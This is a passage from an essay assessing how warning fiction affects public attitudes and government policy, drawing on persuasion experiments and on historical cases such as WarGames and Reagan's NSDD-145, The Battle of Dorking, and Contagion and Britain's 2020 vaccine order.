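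Most of the experiments also had little to do with security. Of the 63 comparisons, 28 concerned health and 22 concerned prejudice against groups such as migrants or people with HIV. Stories seemed to work best against prejudice, perhaps because they let the audience see things from the perspective of someone unlike them, which a story about a failing power grid doesn't do in the same way.

How long the effects last is uncertain. The average effect was 0.20 in experiments where researchers questioned people more than a day after the story, and 0.27 where they questioned them immediately. The difference was not statistically significant, and the experiments used different stories. In studies where researchers questioned people both soon after the story and much later, Rahmani and colleagues found that the effect nearly always declined, although some of it occasionally lasted for more than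 a year. In a review of transportation research, Green and Appel (2024) write that stories change people "at least temporarily".

Rahmani and colleagues separated people's attitudes on an issue from the priority they give it. Priority matters more for agenda-setting, because a story could make an issue seem more urgent without changing anyone's opinion on it. Only four studies measured priority. Their average effect was 0.16, with a range of uncertainty from −0.13 to 0.46, so the evidence on priority is weaker than the evidence on attitudes.

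Earlier reviews disagree about the size of the effect. Braddock and Dillard (2016), in *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives on beliefs, attitudes, intentions*, found a correlation of 0.19 between exposure to a story and attitudes that agreed with it, or roughly 0.39 standard deviations if the groups are of equal size. *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication* pooled 25 studies and found a correlation of only 0.063, or about 0.13 standard deviations. In those health studies, audio and video stories had a significant effect but printed ones did not. Braddock and Dillard found no difference between media, so it is unclear whether novels are less persuasive than films.

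It is also unclear whether a story persuades better than a plain statement of the same facts. Rahmani and colleagues found 14 such comparisons. The average effect on attitudes favoured stories, but the uncertainty range extended from a large advantage for plain messages to a very large one for stories. *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence on beliefs, attitude* reports that statistics influenced beliefs and attitudes more, while stories influenced intentions more. In *The persuasive effects of narratives*, Ma and Nan (2025) examined 30 reviews and concluded that stories have an overall advantage, but that the evidence is mixed when stories are compared with statistics.

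Rahmani and colleagues suggest that the main advantage of stories may be that people choose to watch them. Few members of the public would read a government report on smallpox, but many would watch a thriller about it. Officials read reports as part of their job, so the advantage may be smaller for them. But a busy minister receives far more briefings than anyone can absorb, and may well remember a film better than any of them.

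### Rebellion, killer robots and nuclear war

Few of the studies in these reviews examined politics in the narrow sense. Jones and Paris did so in *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018), running three experiments on dystopian fiction in which a cruel elite rules and the heroes rebel. They randomly assigned participants to groups. According to their article for the political science site Good Authority, the participants were 272 adults from an online marketplace and more than 700 college-age people.

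In the first experiment, participants read part of a novel from the *Hunger Games* or *Divergent* series and watched scenes from its film adaptation, while a control group saw nothing. Both stories raised support for violent political action, and the belief that justice sometimes requires violence, by about eight percentage points. The second experiment tested whether violent images alone would have the same effect. The dystopian film had a significant effect, but violent scenes from the *Fast and the Furious* films, which do not deal with oppressive government, did not.

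The third experiment replaced the action film with real news reports and footage of the 2013 and 2014 protests in Thailand, including tear gas, water cannon and bloody injuries. The news had little effect. Participants who saw the dystopian story were seven to eight points more willing to justify violence than those who saw the news. But the experiment compared a polished story with a heroine to news clips about strangers in a distant country, so it doesn't show that a novel about a power cut would affect people more than a real power cut would.

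Jones and Paris measured what people were prepared to justify, not what they would do, and they think it very unlikely that fiction alone would lead anyone to take to the streets. They also tested the common worry that dark stories make people distrust government or feel powerless, and found no evidence for it. Their participants seem to have learned from what the heroes did. If this is true of warnings generally, audiences may learn as much from how characters respond to a danger as from the danger itself, and a writer who gives the response little thought could accidentally promote a bad one.

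Jones and Paris also mention a study closer to AI, by the political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter. It found that science fiction about "killer robots" did not affect the general population's attitudes to autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a human decision. But it did appear to influence people who consume a lot of science fiction, who may become absorbed more easily or have more examples to draw on. Results for the population as a whole would hide an effect limited to one group.

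Outside an experiment, people who watch a film also hear what others say about it. *The Apocalypse will be Televised* (Underwood, 2011) describes this for *The Day After*, which ABC broadcast in 1983. The network promoted the film for weeks, and news programmes discussed its possible political impact. White House staff circulated a plan to counter any bad publicity by repeating that the threat of mutual destruction was the best way to prevent nuclear war, putting senior officials such as George Shultz and Caspar Weinberger on television to reassure the public, and using red-baiting (accusations of communist sympathy).

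A survey taken after such a broadcast measures the combined effect of the film, the publicity and the administration's rebuttal. If opinion hardly moved, the film might have had no influence, or the rebuttal might have cancelled it out. Viewers may also have differed from non-viewers before the broadcast, since people already worried about nuclear war had more reason to watch.

The film may have had little room to make people more afraid. Underwood cites a poll from late 1981 in which more than three-quarters of Americans expected a nuclear war in their lifetime. The film could still have changed how often they thought about it, or which policy they favoured. Underwood argues that the networks probably confused viewers by mixing fact and fiction in programmes about nuclear war. Green and Brock's experiments give this some support, because the most common mistake among students who forgot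 the label on the murder story was to think that the fictional version was true. A poll of the public can't show how Reagan himself reacted to the film.

### Writing yourself into the disaster

A novel is the same for every reader, so its dangers always happen to somebody else. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested stories in which a dangerous event happens to the reader. Participants first gave the software some information about their lives. One AI agent used it to write an opening in which the event begins for that person, a second predicted how the event would affect them, and a third combined the two into a plot. Participants then continued writing the story themselves for six or seven minutes. Whenever they paused, a fourth agent suggested the next few words, which they could accept or ignore.

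The first experiment had 1,007 participants and concerned science funding. One group used software to write about waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist because the government had cut training grants. Another read an expert-written story about a girl whose cancer was cured by a new therapy. A third used the same software to write about an unrelated topic, either meeting a celebrity or sounds turning into colours. The second experiment, with 894 participants, used the same design, but its topic was a cyber-attack on satellites and its expert-written story was a scenario from a NATO workshop.

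Ashkinaze and colleagues measured how close the risk felt to participants' own lives and which policies they supported. The table gives the differences between groups in standard deviations. The last row is the second row minus the first, a comparison the paper does not test.

| Comparison | Science funding: closeness | Science funding: policy attitudes | Satellites: closeness | Satellites: policy attitudes |
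|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal story against expert's story | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Personal story against unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| Expert's story against unrelated writing | 0.44 | −0.06 | 0.52 | 0.13 |

Writing a personal story made both risks feel closer by almost the same amount. It substantially changed attitudes to satellite security but had little or no effect on attitudes to science funding. Evidently, people can come to feel that a danger is much more real without changing what they want the government to do.

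The last row is the most relevant to ordinary warning fiction, because novels and films are also fixed stories. The experts' stories made the risks feel closer by about half a standard deviation but hardly changed views on policy, and differences as small as 0.13 and −0.06 could easily be chance. The cancer story is a poor stand-in for a warning because it described a cure. The NATO scenario is a much better one, since it was written to show how an attack on satellites would disrupt daily life. By this rough calculation, its effect on policy attitudes was about as small as the average in field experiments on stories in general.

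Ashkinaze and colleagues think attitudes moved less on science funding than on satellites because people had already made up their minds about science funding. It had received about thirty times as much news coverage over the previous two years, and participants' political ideology explained about six times as much of the variation in their views. Differences by familiarity also support this explanation. In the science experiment, the personal story moved the attitudes of people who knew little about the subject by 0.32 compared with the expert's story, and had almost no effect on everyone else. The satellite experiment showed a similar but less clear pattern.

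This explanation is plausible, but the experiments did not test it directly. They also used different questions to measure attitudes. The first experiment used two, and because the answers barely changed, the second used seven new ones. Some of the gap between 0.16 and 0.54 may come from this change, although Ashkinaze and colleagues looked for other explanations and found less support for them.

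Their results also raise doubts about how much transportation, or absorption in a story, explains changes in attitudes. Participants who felt closer to the risk were more absorbed, but closeness accounted for most of the link with attitudes, and the personal story increased absorption only by making people feel closer to the risk. Green and Brock had stressed that a reader can be absorbed in *Hamlet* without expecting it to affect current politics. Both accounts can be right, because absorption may be enough to change a belief about loyalty or crime, while support for public spending depends more on whether people think the danger could reach them. But Ashkinaze and colleagues measured closeness and attitudes at the same time, so they can't be sure that one caused the other.

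In participants' comments, the 14-month wait was the second most common reason given both for the story working and for it failing. This concrete mechanism helped some lay people picture the problem and gave others a claim to reject. In the satellite experiment, 29 of the 78 substantive complaints were that the story was implausible, and one participant called it "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Yet attitudes moved most in this experiment, so a story can evidently change attitudes even when a fair number of people find it implausible.

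About a sixth of the complaints about the satellite story were that it described the disruption without explaining how the attack had caused it or how better policy could prevent it. About a third of the favourable comments came from people who had discovered how much they relied on satellites, often for paying by card. A good briefing could also have taught them this.

Ashkinaze and colleagues warn that the same method could make an invented risk feel personal. People therefore can't tell whether a danger is real from how close it feels.

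### From the public to officials

The people in these experiments were mostly students and members of online panels. Officials know more about some subjects, have staff to advise them, and can act on what they read. It isn't obvious whether these differences make officials easier or harder to influence.

Specialists would be harder to influence because they already know the subject. If a story about science funding has almost no effect on people who follow the issue, a novel about satellite attacks is unlikely to change the mind of someone who has spent twenty years protecting satellites. But the people with the most authority are often not specialists. A president or minister deals with dozens of subjects and may know little more about most of them than an attentive newspaper reader. The experiments therefore suggest that fiction should have the most influence on senior generalists reading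 about a danger that is new to politics, and the least on career experts and on issues the parties have argued over for years.

An average effect also doesn't show much about how a story affects any one reader. A government that responds to public opinion may ignore a shift of a few percentage points, but a directive can depend on a single person. In both of Ashkinaze and colleagues' experiments, the personal story mainly reduced the number of people who felt that the issue had very little to do with them, and had less effect on those who already felt involved. The effect in Young and Carpenter's killer-robot study also varied between people. A film that had no measured effect on the public might still have influenced a president who loved science fiction, and a film's success with the public is poor evidence that it influenced the president.

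Most policies take longer to produce than these effects have been shown to last. Ashkinaze and colleagues asked for participants' views immediately after the task, whereas even the HMO plan took almost four years to become law. An official who asks for a briefing the next morning may avoid this problem, because the staff will keep working after the official's alarm has faded. If an alarmed official has nothing to ask for, the alarm will probably have weakened by the next budget.

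Officials also have to persuade other people. The experiments recorded what individuals thought after reading or watching alone or among strangers, with no colleague arguing the other side. A gripping novel may make a minister less inclined to question it, but the finance ministry's representative at the next meeting probably hasn't read it and will object to the cost of the minister's proposal.

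## Who has to see the story?

On 8 June 1983, President Reagan described the plot of *WarGames* at a White House meeting about nuclear arms talks. No one else there had seen the film, and some of the 16 members of Congress present tried not to smile. Fifteen months later he signed National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145), which set a national policy on the security of government computers. If the film led to the directive, a story can change policy even when only one powerful person in the room has seen it. But the link is harder to establish than most retellings suggest.

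### From RAND to Camp David

The journalist Fred Kaplan gives the fullest account in *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack* (2016). In 1980 Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes were writing a script in which a teenager breaks into the computer of NORAD, the command that watches for missile attacks on North America. A hacker friend had told them about "demon-dialing", in which a modem rings every number in an area code and records the ones where another modem answers. Lasker and Parkes didn't know whether anyone could reach a military computer by telephone.

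Lasker lived near RAND, whose press office sent the two writers to Willis Ware, the head of its computer science department. Ware had helped to design software for the real NORAD computer. He told them that the computer officially had no open lines, but that some officers liked to work from home at weekends and left a port open, so anyone who dialled the right number could get in.

The film's break-in illustrated a general danger that Ware, an expert, had described in a 1967 paper, just before the Pentagon launched the ARPAnet, a forerunner of the internet. He wrote that security was not a problem while a computer sat alone in a closed room. Once many people could reach it from unprotected places, a skilled intruder could take secret files along with ordinary ones.

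The film reached Reagan through a family friendship. In MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity*, Lasker recalls that the Reagans often came to his parents' dinner parties when he was a boy. Shortly before the film opened, he spotted Nancy Reagan in a motorcade on a California freeway and signalled that he would call her. The next day he called her office and arranged a screening. A list kept by the Reagan Library shows that the president watched the film at Camp David on 4 June, the day after it opened, and that it was his third film in three nights.

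Mark Weinberg, a press aide who was there, told MEL that nobody spoke at the end until Nancy Reagan asked whether it could really happen. The president's doctor said yes, referring to the hero's trick of working a payphone with the ring from a soda can, which he said he had done himself.

By Kaplan's account, Reagan asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, almost the same question the following Wednesday. Vessey's staff passed it to Donald Latham, the assistant secretary of defense for communications and intelligence and a former analyst at the National Security Agency (NSA). Latham knew that the NSA had long been breaking into Soviet and Chinese communications, and reasoned that other countries could do the same to the United States. A week after the meeting, Vessey told Reagan that "the problem is much worse than you think". Kaplan says this exchange led to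 a series of memos and studies that ended in NSDD-145, with Latham as its main author.

### What Reagan ordered

Reagan signed the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984) on 17 September 1984. It replaced President Carter's 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications and extended the policy to computers. Agencies had to use whatever means were necessary to secure any system that handled classified information, and had to protect systems with other sensitive government information in proportion to the threat and the possible damage.

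The Defense Department and the NSA gained most from it. Reagan made the secretary of defense responsible for carrying out the policy across the government, and named the director of the NSA "national manager". The director could test government systems for weaknesses, approve security standards and equipment, and review what departments spent on security. A new interagency committee would write the detailed rules. The assistant secretary who held Latham's job would chair it, and NSA staff would run its office. A steering group of cabinet members, led by the national security adviser, would oversee the committee.

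The directive gave the NSA, an intelligence agency within the Defense Department, a large say over the computers of civilian departments. Kaplan writes that it put the NSA in charge of securing all the nation's computers, including those of businesses and private citizens, but the text doesn't go that far. Officials were to encourage, advise and sometimes assist private companies, and the NSA could not examine another department's facilities without the approval of that department's head.

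### How much of this is on paper

The date of the screening and the text of the directive are documented. Kaplan is the main source for Reagan's question and Vessey's reply, which he published 33 years later. He says he used interviews with participants and documents in the Reagan Library, but doesn't say which details came from which source. Parkes said in The Christian Science Monitor's podcast *Screenwriter Walter Parkes on how fiction can inspire change* that he had not known of the film's effect on policy until Kaplan interviewed him. Weinberg supports part of Kaplan's account, that Reagan later mentioned the film to a group of congressmen.

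Reagan's exact words matter because the film shows two dangers. An outsider breaks into a military computer, and the computer then nearly starts a nuclear war by mistake. Kaplan's article quotes Reagan as asking only whether "something like this" could really happen. The next sentence, about someone breaking into sensitive computers, is outside the quotation marks. New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* (2018) later attributed both sentences to Reagan. According to The Washington Times (2018), Reagan was worried about an accidental launch. If he asked only the vaguer question, the Pentagon decided which danger he meant, and a former NSA analyst would naturally have thought of the break-in.

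The documented history of the directive itself begins in late August 1983. On a routing sheet dated 7 September, filed with a draft in the CIA's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), a CIA officer wrote that Ken deGraffenreid of the National Security Council staff had convened a small group to rewrite Carter's directive. The group first met on 29 August, about eleven weeks after Vessey's answer, and the NSA had already written a draft for it. The officer noted that adding computers significantly changed the directive's scope and that the NSA's role was controversial. Neither the sheet nor the draft mentions the film or a question from the president.

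The draft then stopped covering computers for a while. According to an internal CIA note of 7 February 1984, the agency's deputy director had managed to get the draft limited to communications security, and the NSA had just produced a new version containing everything the CIA had opposed. This fits poorly with the usual story. If the drafters had understood that the president wanted something done about computer break-ins, a rival agency should have found it very hard to remove computers from the draft. Perhaps few of the drafters knew that he had asked.

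Several other causes could have produced a computer policy at about this time. The CIA's *Reports on Computer Security for SCI-Handling Systems* (1985) dates the start of the agency director's computer security project to April 1983, two months before the film. The NSA had known about the danger for years and had an obvious interest in a larger role. Ware was a friend of Latham's and had served on the NSA's scientific advisory board, so some of the right people had heard his warnings, even though Kaplan says they went unheeded for decades.

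That summer the FBI also tracked down the 414s, a group of young Milwaukee hackers named after their area code. They had broken into dozens of computers, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory. The case became national news shortly before deGraffenreid's group first met, so the timing fits the 414s at least as well as it fits the film. Congress was also taking an interest, and in October its auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), called for a comprehensive policy in the testimony *Telecommunications Security and Privacy* (1983).

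The wording of the directive suggests that the older worries shaped it most. It focuses on espionage by hostile foreign intelligence services and mentions terrorists and criminals as other users of the same technology. It doesn't mention curious teenagers, either the fictional kind from Hollywood or the real ones from Milwaukee.

The film certainly got Reagan's attention. If Kaplan's witnesses are right, it also led him to ask for a briefing, and so affected the agenda, and it may well have sped up the drafting. There is no sign that it influenced the choice of proposal, which the NSA supplied. A memo from the summer of 1983 connecting the drafting group to the president's question would make the case much stronger, but Kaplan's article quotes none.

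### What made Reagan receptive

A good deal of evidence from before June 1983 suggests that Reagan was receptive. He had been a film actor, and according to the Reagan Library's list, he watched films regularly from the month he took office. He had loved science fiction since childhood, especially Edgar Rice Burroughs's stories about Mars. In March 1983 he proposed a shield against nuclear missiles in a speech that New America says borrowed language from reports by a council led by two science-fiction writers.

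Benjamin Griffin's dissertation, *The Good Guys Win* (2018), argues that westerns, science fiction and Tom Clancy's thrillers gave Reagan what Daniel and Musgrave call "synthetic experiences" and helped him imagine the near future. People who worked for Reagan disagreed about the value of his storytelling. David Stockman, his first budget director, described him sitting silently through meetings until some word set him off on an anecdote. George Shultz, his secretary of state, thought Reagan told stories to convey a larger message, which sometimes mattered more to him than the facts.

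Weinberg objects that Reagan watched films to be entertained, and that he had settled his views on nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union long before he reached Camp David. Sylvan raised the same doubt about politicians who quoted Clancy. The objection is convincing on nuclear weapons, where Reagan's views were old and strong. It is less convincing on computer break-ins, because he is not known to have had any views about them. The experiments on fiction also suggest that a story has the most effect on people who know little about its subject.

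A receptive elite reader needs the right disposition, access to the story, authority over the matter and staff who can check the claim. Reagan had all four in June 1983, which is unusual because they often belong to different people.

He had access because Lasker knew his wife. Without such a connection, a story has to become well known enough to reach senior officials by itself, as *AI 2027*, a scenario about advanced AI, reached Vice President JD Vance. Access also may not be enough if the official can't set the policy. Lasker and Parkes had a drink with General James Hartinger, who ran NORAD, and Lasker says Hartinger loved their message about keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons. But Hartinger could not make policy for the whole government.

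Ware and Latham knew more about the danger than Reagan ever would and didn't need a film to persuade them, but neither had the authority to give orders to the Treasury or the CIA. If the film made a difference, it did so by conveying what people like them knew to Reagan, who had the most authority. It may have done this better than a report would have, since Ware's paper had already been available for sixteen years.

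The staff matter because someone who thinks in stories may accept false ones as readily as true ones. Griffin argues that Reagan's narrow reading also reinforced stereotypes about the developing world, and that the resulting policies contributed to great suffering in Latin America, South Africa and the Middle East. Shultz conceded that Reagan could let himself be deceived, "sometimes almost knowingly". After *WarGames*, Reagan asked whether the story was plausible, and the Pentagon had people who could tell him within a week.

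However, Latham, who checked the claim, also had a stake in the answer. He confirmed the danger, then wrote a policy that gave new powers to his former agency and a committee chairmanship to his own office. Veneman had at least brought his own physician to check on Ellwood. Latham seems to have been right about the danger, and the CIA, which fought the NSA's drafts, was running its own computer security project. But because the president relied on the same official to confirm the threat and design the response, he had no easy way to find out whether a more modest response would be enough.

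Reagan's viewing habits also provide a rare test, because the viewer stays the same while the story changes. The Reagan Library's incomplete list, which omits *The Day After*, has about fifty screenings for 1983 alone. Several of the films he watched in those years were about national security. *Octopussy* involves a nuclear bomb at an American air base, *Never Say Never Again* involves stolen nuclear warheads, and in *Red Dawn*, which he saw ten days before signing NSDD-145, Soviet troops invade the United States. Reagan had the same disposition, authority and staff each time, yet nobody seems to have traced a directive to any of these films. A receptive viewer in high office is therefore not enough. Something about *WarGames*, or about the state of computer policy in 1983, must have made the difference.

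### One viewer or millions

The box-office success of *WarGames* probably had little to do with Reagan's question, which he asked five days after the film opened. He also did not need anyone to agree with him. Even if the people who heard him describe the plot were sceptical, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs had to answer a question from the president.

Members of Congress have to persuade one another, so the film's fame was more useful there. According to Kevin Bankston, a technology lawyer interviewed by MEL, committees considering bills against hacking watched clips from the film, and it was even described as a realistic picture of the threat. In 1984 Congress passed the first federal provisions against hacking, which it later expanded into the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. This fits Hudson's point that a story helps to win over colleagues only if they know it. But by then Congress was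 also worried about the 414s, so the film wasn't the only influence.

A mass audience can therefore partly make up for the lack of a single powerful reader, but only by influencing people in power. It gives them a shared example and perhaps a sense that voters care. It has much less effect if they oppose the message, as the White House did with *The Day After*.

### What survived

Objections to NSDD-145 began while officials were still drafting it, long before Reagan left office. The CIA's *Comparison of Proposed NSDO with PD-24* asked whether the Defense Department and the NSA were suited to guard the whole government's interest in privacy, and suggested that the attorney general look into the legal questions. The drafters made some concessions. An undated White House draft would have let the NSA's director approve the computer security standards that the Commerce Department published for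 civilian agencies, but the final text gave that power to the steering group.

At first the directive was fairly well received. GAO testified in *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985) that it was a positive step, and that it broadly followed what a House subcommittee had recommended on sensitive information. In October 1986 the new machinery produced the Systems Security Steering Group's *National Policy on Protection of Sensitive, but Unclassified Information* (1986). (MEL's statement that privacy concerns kept the interagency committee from ever being formed appears to be wrong.)

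Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat in the House and a strong defender of civil liberties, did not want the NSA, an agency created to intercept foreign communications, to have any part in Americans' daily lives. He sponsored the Computer Security Act, which Congress passed in 1987. It gave the National Bureau of Standards, a civilian agency, the job of setting security standards for federal computers that held sensitive but unclassified information. The NSA could advise on these standards but kept its leading role only for classified and other national security systems.

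The dispute was over who should be in charge. GAO's *The Computer Security Act of 1987* (1987), testimony on the bill that February, noted that NSDD-145 already addressed much of the bill's underlying purpose. Congress agreed that government computers needed protection and that somebody should set standards, but it rejected the arrangement Latham had designed, which was the part of the policy the film had influenced least.

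The directive lost its powers while Reagan, who had been receptive to the story, was still president. He signed the Act himself in January 1988. Congress had never voted for the arrangement, so it had no particular reason to keep it. The privacy objections that officials had raised in 1983 and 1984 still applied when Brooks took them up.

Only the part that agencies backed and Congress had left alone remained. In July 1990 President George H. W. Bush signed National Security Directive 42, a revised version of NSDD-145 that the National Security Council (1992) later released in part. It established a new interagency committee to write policies and standards for national security systems (Hansche, *Committee National Security Systems*). Reagan had been out of office for eighteen months by then, and the work no longer depended on a president's interest in films.

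## When does timing decide the outcome?

The effect of *WarGames* is hard to separate from everything else that happened in the summer of 1983. Two other cases have clearer timing. *The Battle of Dorking*, a story about a German invasion of Britain, appeared in May 1871, a few months after France lost its war with Prussia. *Contagion*, a film about a pandemic, came out nine years before Britain had to buy vaccines during a real one.

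### An invasion that sold 110,000 copies

George Chesney, an army engineer who had spent most of his career in India, approached the editor of Blackwood's Magazine within days of the French defeat, according to Joanna van der Lande of the Dorking Museum. In his story, an old man tells his grandchildren how Britain fell fifty years earlier. The enemy destroys the Royal Navy with secret weapons, or "fatal engines", according to SF Encyclopedia's entry *Battle of Dorking*. The invaders land in Sussex, beat a largely volunteer army at Dorking, a railway junction south of London, and break up the empire. Chesney freely admitted that he was writing propaganda for better defences.

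Kirkwood (2012) reports in *The Impact of Fiction on Public Debate in Late Victorian Britain* that Blackwood's reprinted its May issue seven times, and that a sixpenny booklet of the story sold more than 80,000 copies in June and another 30,000 in July. Translations into six languages appeared within the year, as did many imitations and replies, which The Riddle of the Sands' *Reactions to The Battle of Dorking* lists. Some writers continued the story, some explained why it could never happen, and at least one retold the battle from the German side.

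Few works of warning fiction get a public reply from the head of government. Chesney's did, but the prime minister, William Gladstone, was trying to hold down military spending and was a very unreceptive reader. He told a Liberal working men's association at Whitby that he could have tolerated the story if the British had been able to keep it to themselves. It made them look ridiculous abroad, he said, and at home such things led to "the spending of more and more of your money".

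Members of Parliament were soon using "Battle of Dorking" as shorthand for a defeat that better preparation would have prevented. In August 1871 the Marquess of Hertford listed the real battles that had driven Prussia, Austria and France to reform their armies, and prayed that Britain would not need a Battle of Dorking to do the same. Lord Charles Beresford was still citing the story in 1877, in a speech about torpedoes. It had become a symbol in Kingdon's sense, giving a name to a worry that the war in France had already created.

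Within about a year, the magazine story had also led soldiers and politicians to a more technical debate, held in public, about whether an enemy could get an army across the Channel. William Vernon Harcourt, a Liberal MP, wrote to The Times in January 1872 that an invasion was impossible. In a lecture that May, he said the British army had needed 400 transports to cross the Black Sea in the Crimean War. An engineer officer replied with the official figure, less than a quarter of that, and Chesney's brother Charles, a professor of military history, found further mistakes. By June, Harcourt was using Charles Chesney's troop numbers.

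### What the War Office had already decided

Kirkwood also says the idea for the army's manoeuvres of September 1871 came from *The Battle of Dorking*. About 33,000 troops took part in them along the North Downs, the hills where Chesney had set his battle.

The dates rule this out. Edward Cardwell, the secretary of state for war, gave the Commons a chronology that August, recorded in Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. In early February the general commanding at Aldershot proposed marching 15,000 to 20,000 regular soldiers to the New Forest. On 11 March a War Office meeting, whose minute Cardwell read out, decided instead on a camp of 30,000 men near Aldershot, including militia and volunteers. The government was copying Prussia's yearly exercises. Blackwood's did not publish the story until May.

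The War Office was still arguing about the exact ground in July, so the story could have influenced the choice. But Cardwell had practical reasons for giving up the main alternative, in Berkshire. The harvest was late, the water supply was doubtful, and farmers did not want to hire out their horses. He went back to open land near Aldershot, much as the March minute had specified.

The larger reforms were also under way. On 16 February Cardwell had asked for £15.85 million for the army, £2.89 million more than the year before. About £1 million of the increase paid for 20,000 men whom Parliament had added in 1870. In the same speech, also in Hansard, he said the government was acting now because the war in Europe had given the public an interest in military organisation that had been "very difficult to evoke" in earlier years. His bill to end the purchase of officers' commissions was before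 the Commons in March.

Evidence of a policy window is rarely this good, because the minister responsible described the window in public three months before the story appeared, when nobody yet knew what would come of it. Chesney's story sold well partly because the public had just watched France collapse, but it came late for the War Office. Whether a story is well timed depends on the government's calendar as well as the public's mood, and the right moments for the two may be months apart.

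Chesney wanted higher military spending, but the estimates for 1872–73, also in Hansard, were lower than the previous year's and provided for 1,398 fewer men. This doesn't prove that the story had no influence on spending. Cardwell had warned that about £1 million of the 1871 increase was for costs that would not recur, so some fall was likely, and the government might have cut more without the panic.

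Later resemblances between the story and defence planning are harder to judge. An official exercise in 1875 imagined an army landing on the Sussex coast and marching on London while the defenders held the passes at Dorking and Guildford. By 1903 the army had finished thirteen forts to protect London, three of which overlooked the fictional battlefield. Kirkwood finds this striking but concedes that nobody can show that the story led directly to the forts. The North Downs lie between the south coast and London, so any competent officer planning to stop an invader would have considered them. Chesney, a competent officer himself, probably set his battle there for that reason.

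His plain policy writing seems to have done better. In 1868 he had published *Indian Polity*, a book on the administration of India whose proposals included abolishing the country's separate regional armies. Within a year, someone wrote to a newspaper accusing the secretary of state for India of plagiarising the book in a speech. The book had no mass audience, but it contained measures officials could copy, and governments adopted many of them over the following decades.

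### A film remembered nine years later

In Steven Soderbergh's *Contagion*, health officials try to contain a virus that kills at least a quarter of the people who catch it. They get a vaccine, but there isn't enough for everyone. The film had no known effect on government policy for nine years. Matt Hancock was a newly elected backbench MP when it came out (Bush 2021, *Contagion helped Matt Hancock out of trouble*), and by 2020 he was health secretary.

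On 3 February 2021, when more than nine million people in the UK had already had a first vaccine dose, Hancock said on the radio that he had learned from the film. *Matt Hancock tells LBC how film Contagion alerted him to global vaccine* (Grafton-Green, 2021) reports two lessons. The first was that demand for a successful vaccine would be huge, so Britain should order enough for every adult. The second was that the greatest stress would come after scientists had succeeded, when people argued over who should be vaccinated first, so ministers should get clinical advice on the order early. Hancock added that he "wouldn't say that film is my primary source of advice", and said on television that day that it "wasn't my only source", according to ITV's *Covid* (2021).

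*Sixth Witness Statement of Matt Hancock* (Hancock, 2025), given to the public inquiry into the pandemic, is the fullest account of the order. It is more complicated than the bolder popular version, in which officials recommended 30 million doses of the Oxford-AstraZeneca vaccine and Hancock, with the film in mind, insisted on 100 million.

In April 2020, officials recommended a partnership with the American company Merck, under which Britain could only "expect" to receive some of the first batches. Hancock refused. He feared a scramble as soon as regulators approved a vaccine, and thought the United States might use its laws to claim supplies made there. AstraZeneca then offered enough for 30 million people. By his account, he asked for 100 million doses and the company readily agreed. The parties settled the main terms on 17 May. The government's announcement, reproduced in PharmaShots'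 *Funding and manufacturing boost for UK vaccine programme*, promised up to 30 million doses by September, out of a total of 100 million.

A second dispute arose in June, when some members of the Vaccine Taskforce, the body set up that spring to buy vaccines, wanted to order only for the most vulnerable. Hancock's briefing for a meeting on 19 June was based on vaccinating between 30 and 50 million people. He says he insisted on overturning this, "and as a result we bought for everyone".

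The figure of 30 million therefore appears with three meanings: people covered by the company's first offer, doses due by September, and the low end of a planning range. The popular version may have merged them. The June victory also looks smaller because 100 million doses, at two each, cover 50 million people, the top of the range in the briefing. That is close to the number of adults in the UK, but well short of the whole population. Hancock may have stopped officials from cutting back an order that the government had already announced. The minutes of that meeting would help show whether he did.

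### How far to believe the minister

Hancock's account has several weaknesses as evidence that the film mattered. He first publicly linked the film to the order after the order had proved a success, whereas Reagan is supposed to have asked his question before anyone had acted. Hancock was also describing his own foresight. Bush thought the story politically convenient, because praising a film let Hancock avoid drawing attention to failures outside his department.

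He had other reasons to want plenty of vaccine. In 2019 he had asked the Treasury for £200 million to bring vaccine manufacture to Britain, but an election delayed the budget until March 2020, when the pandemic had already arrived. On 28 January 2020 his advisers told him that as many as 820,000 people in the UK might die in a reasonable worst case, and he replied that he wanted a vaccine by Christmas. When he explained the 100 million doses to the inquiry, he cited the interests of taxpayers, the likely scramble for doses and the fact that almost everybody would almost certainly want a working vaccine. He did not mention the film in those passages.

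Other people also contributed to the result. Two other ministers signed the order with Hancock. The Medicine Maker, a trade magazine, calls the Taskforce and its head, Kate Bingham, the driving force behind Britain's vaccine strategy. According to BBC's *Covid*, the government had secured 407 million doses by February 2021, so the order that Hancock connected with the film was about a quarter of the total.

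Still, his claim is modest, and parts of it fit the record. The film shows a scramble for scarce vaccine, which he says he feared in April. The lesson about priority gets less attention but fits at least as well. Hancock commissioned advice early, and the government's vaccination committee produced an interim order of priority on 12 June 2020, almost six months before the first injection. When ministers began to argue in November, with the education department pressing for teachers to go first, the clinical list was ready and stayed in place. The committee exists to give such advice and would surely have given it at some point, so any influence the film had here was on how soon Hancock asked.

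If Daniel and Musgrave are right about synthetic experiences, memory of a film can work like this without the minister noticing. Hancock had never managed a pandemic but had seen one on screen. The film plausibly made a shortage easy for him to picture and made him somewhat more stubborn when arguing over quantities. If so, it influenced the choice of proposal, but it could not have put vaccines on the agenda, because the virus had already put them there.

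### Three kinds of timing

When a story follows a shock, as *The Battle of Dorking* did, its readers are already frightened, and it can give their fear a name and prolong it. But the shock has already made reform possible, and ministers may have chosen their proposals before the author finishes writing. Nobody has found a measure that entered the government's plans because of Chesney. His story appeared after Cardwell had put reform on the agenda but while Parliament was still deciding, so it might have changed the details of a bill. But its main demand was for more money, which Gladstone did not want to spend.

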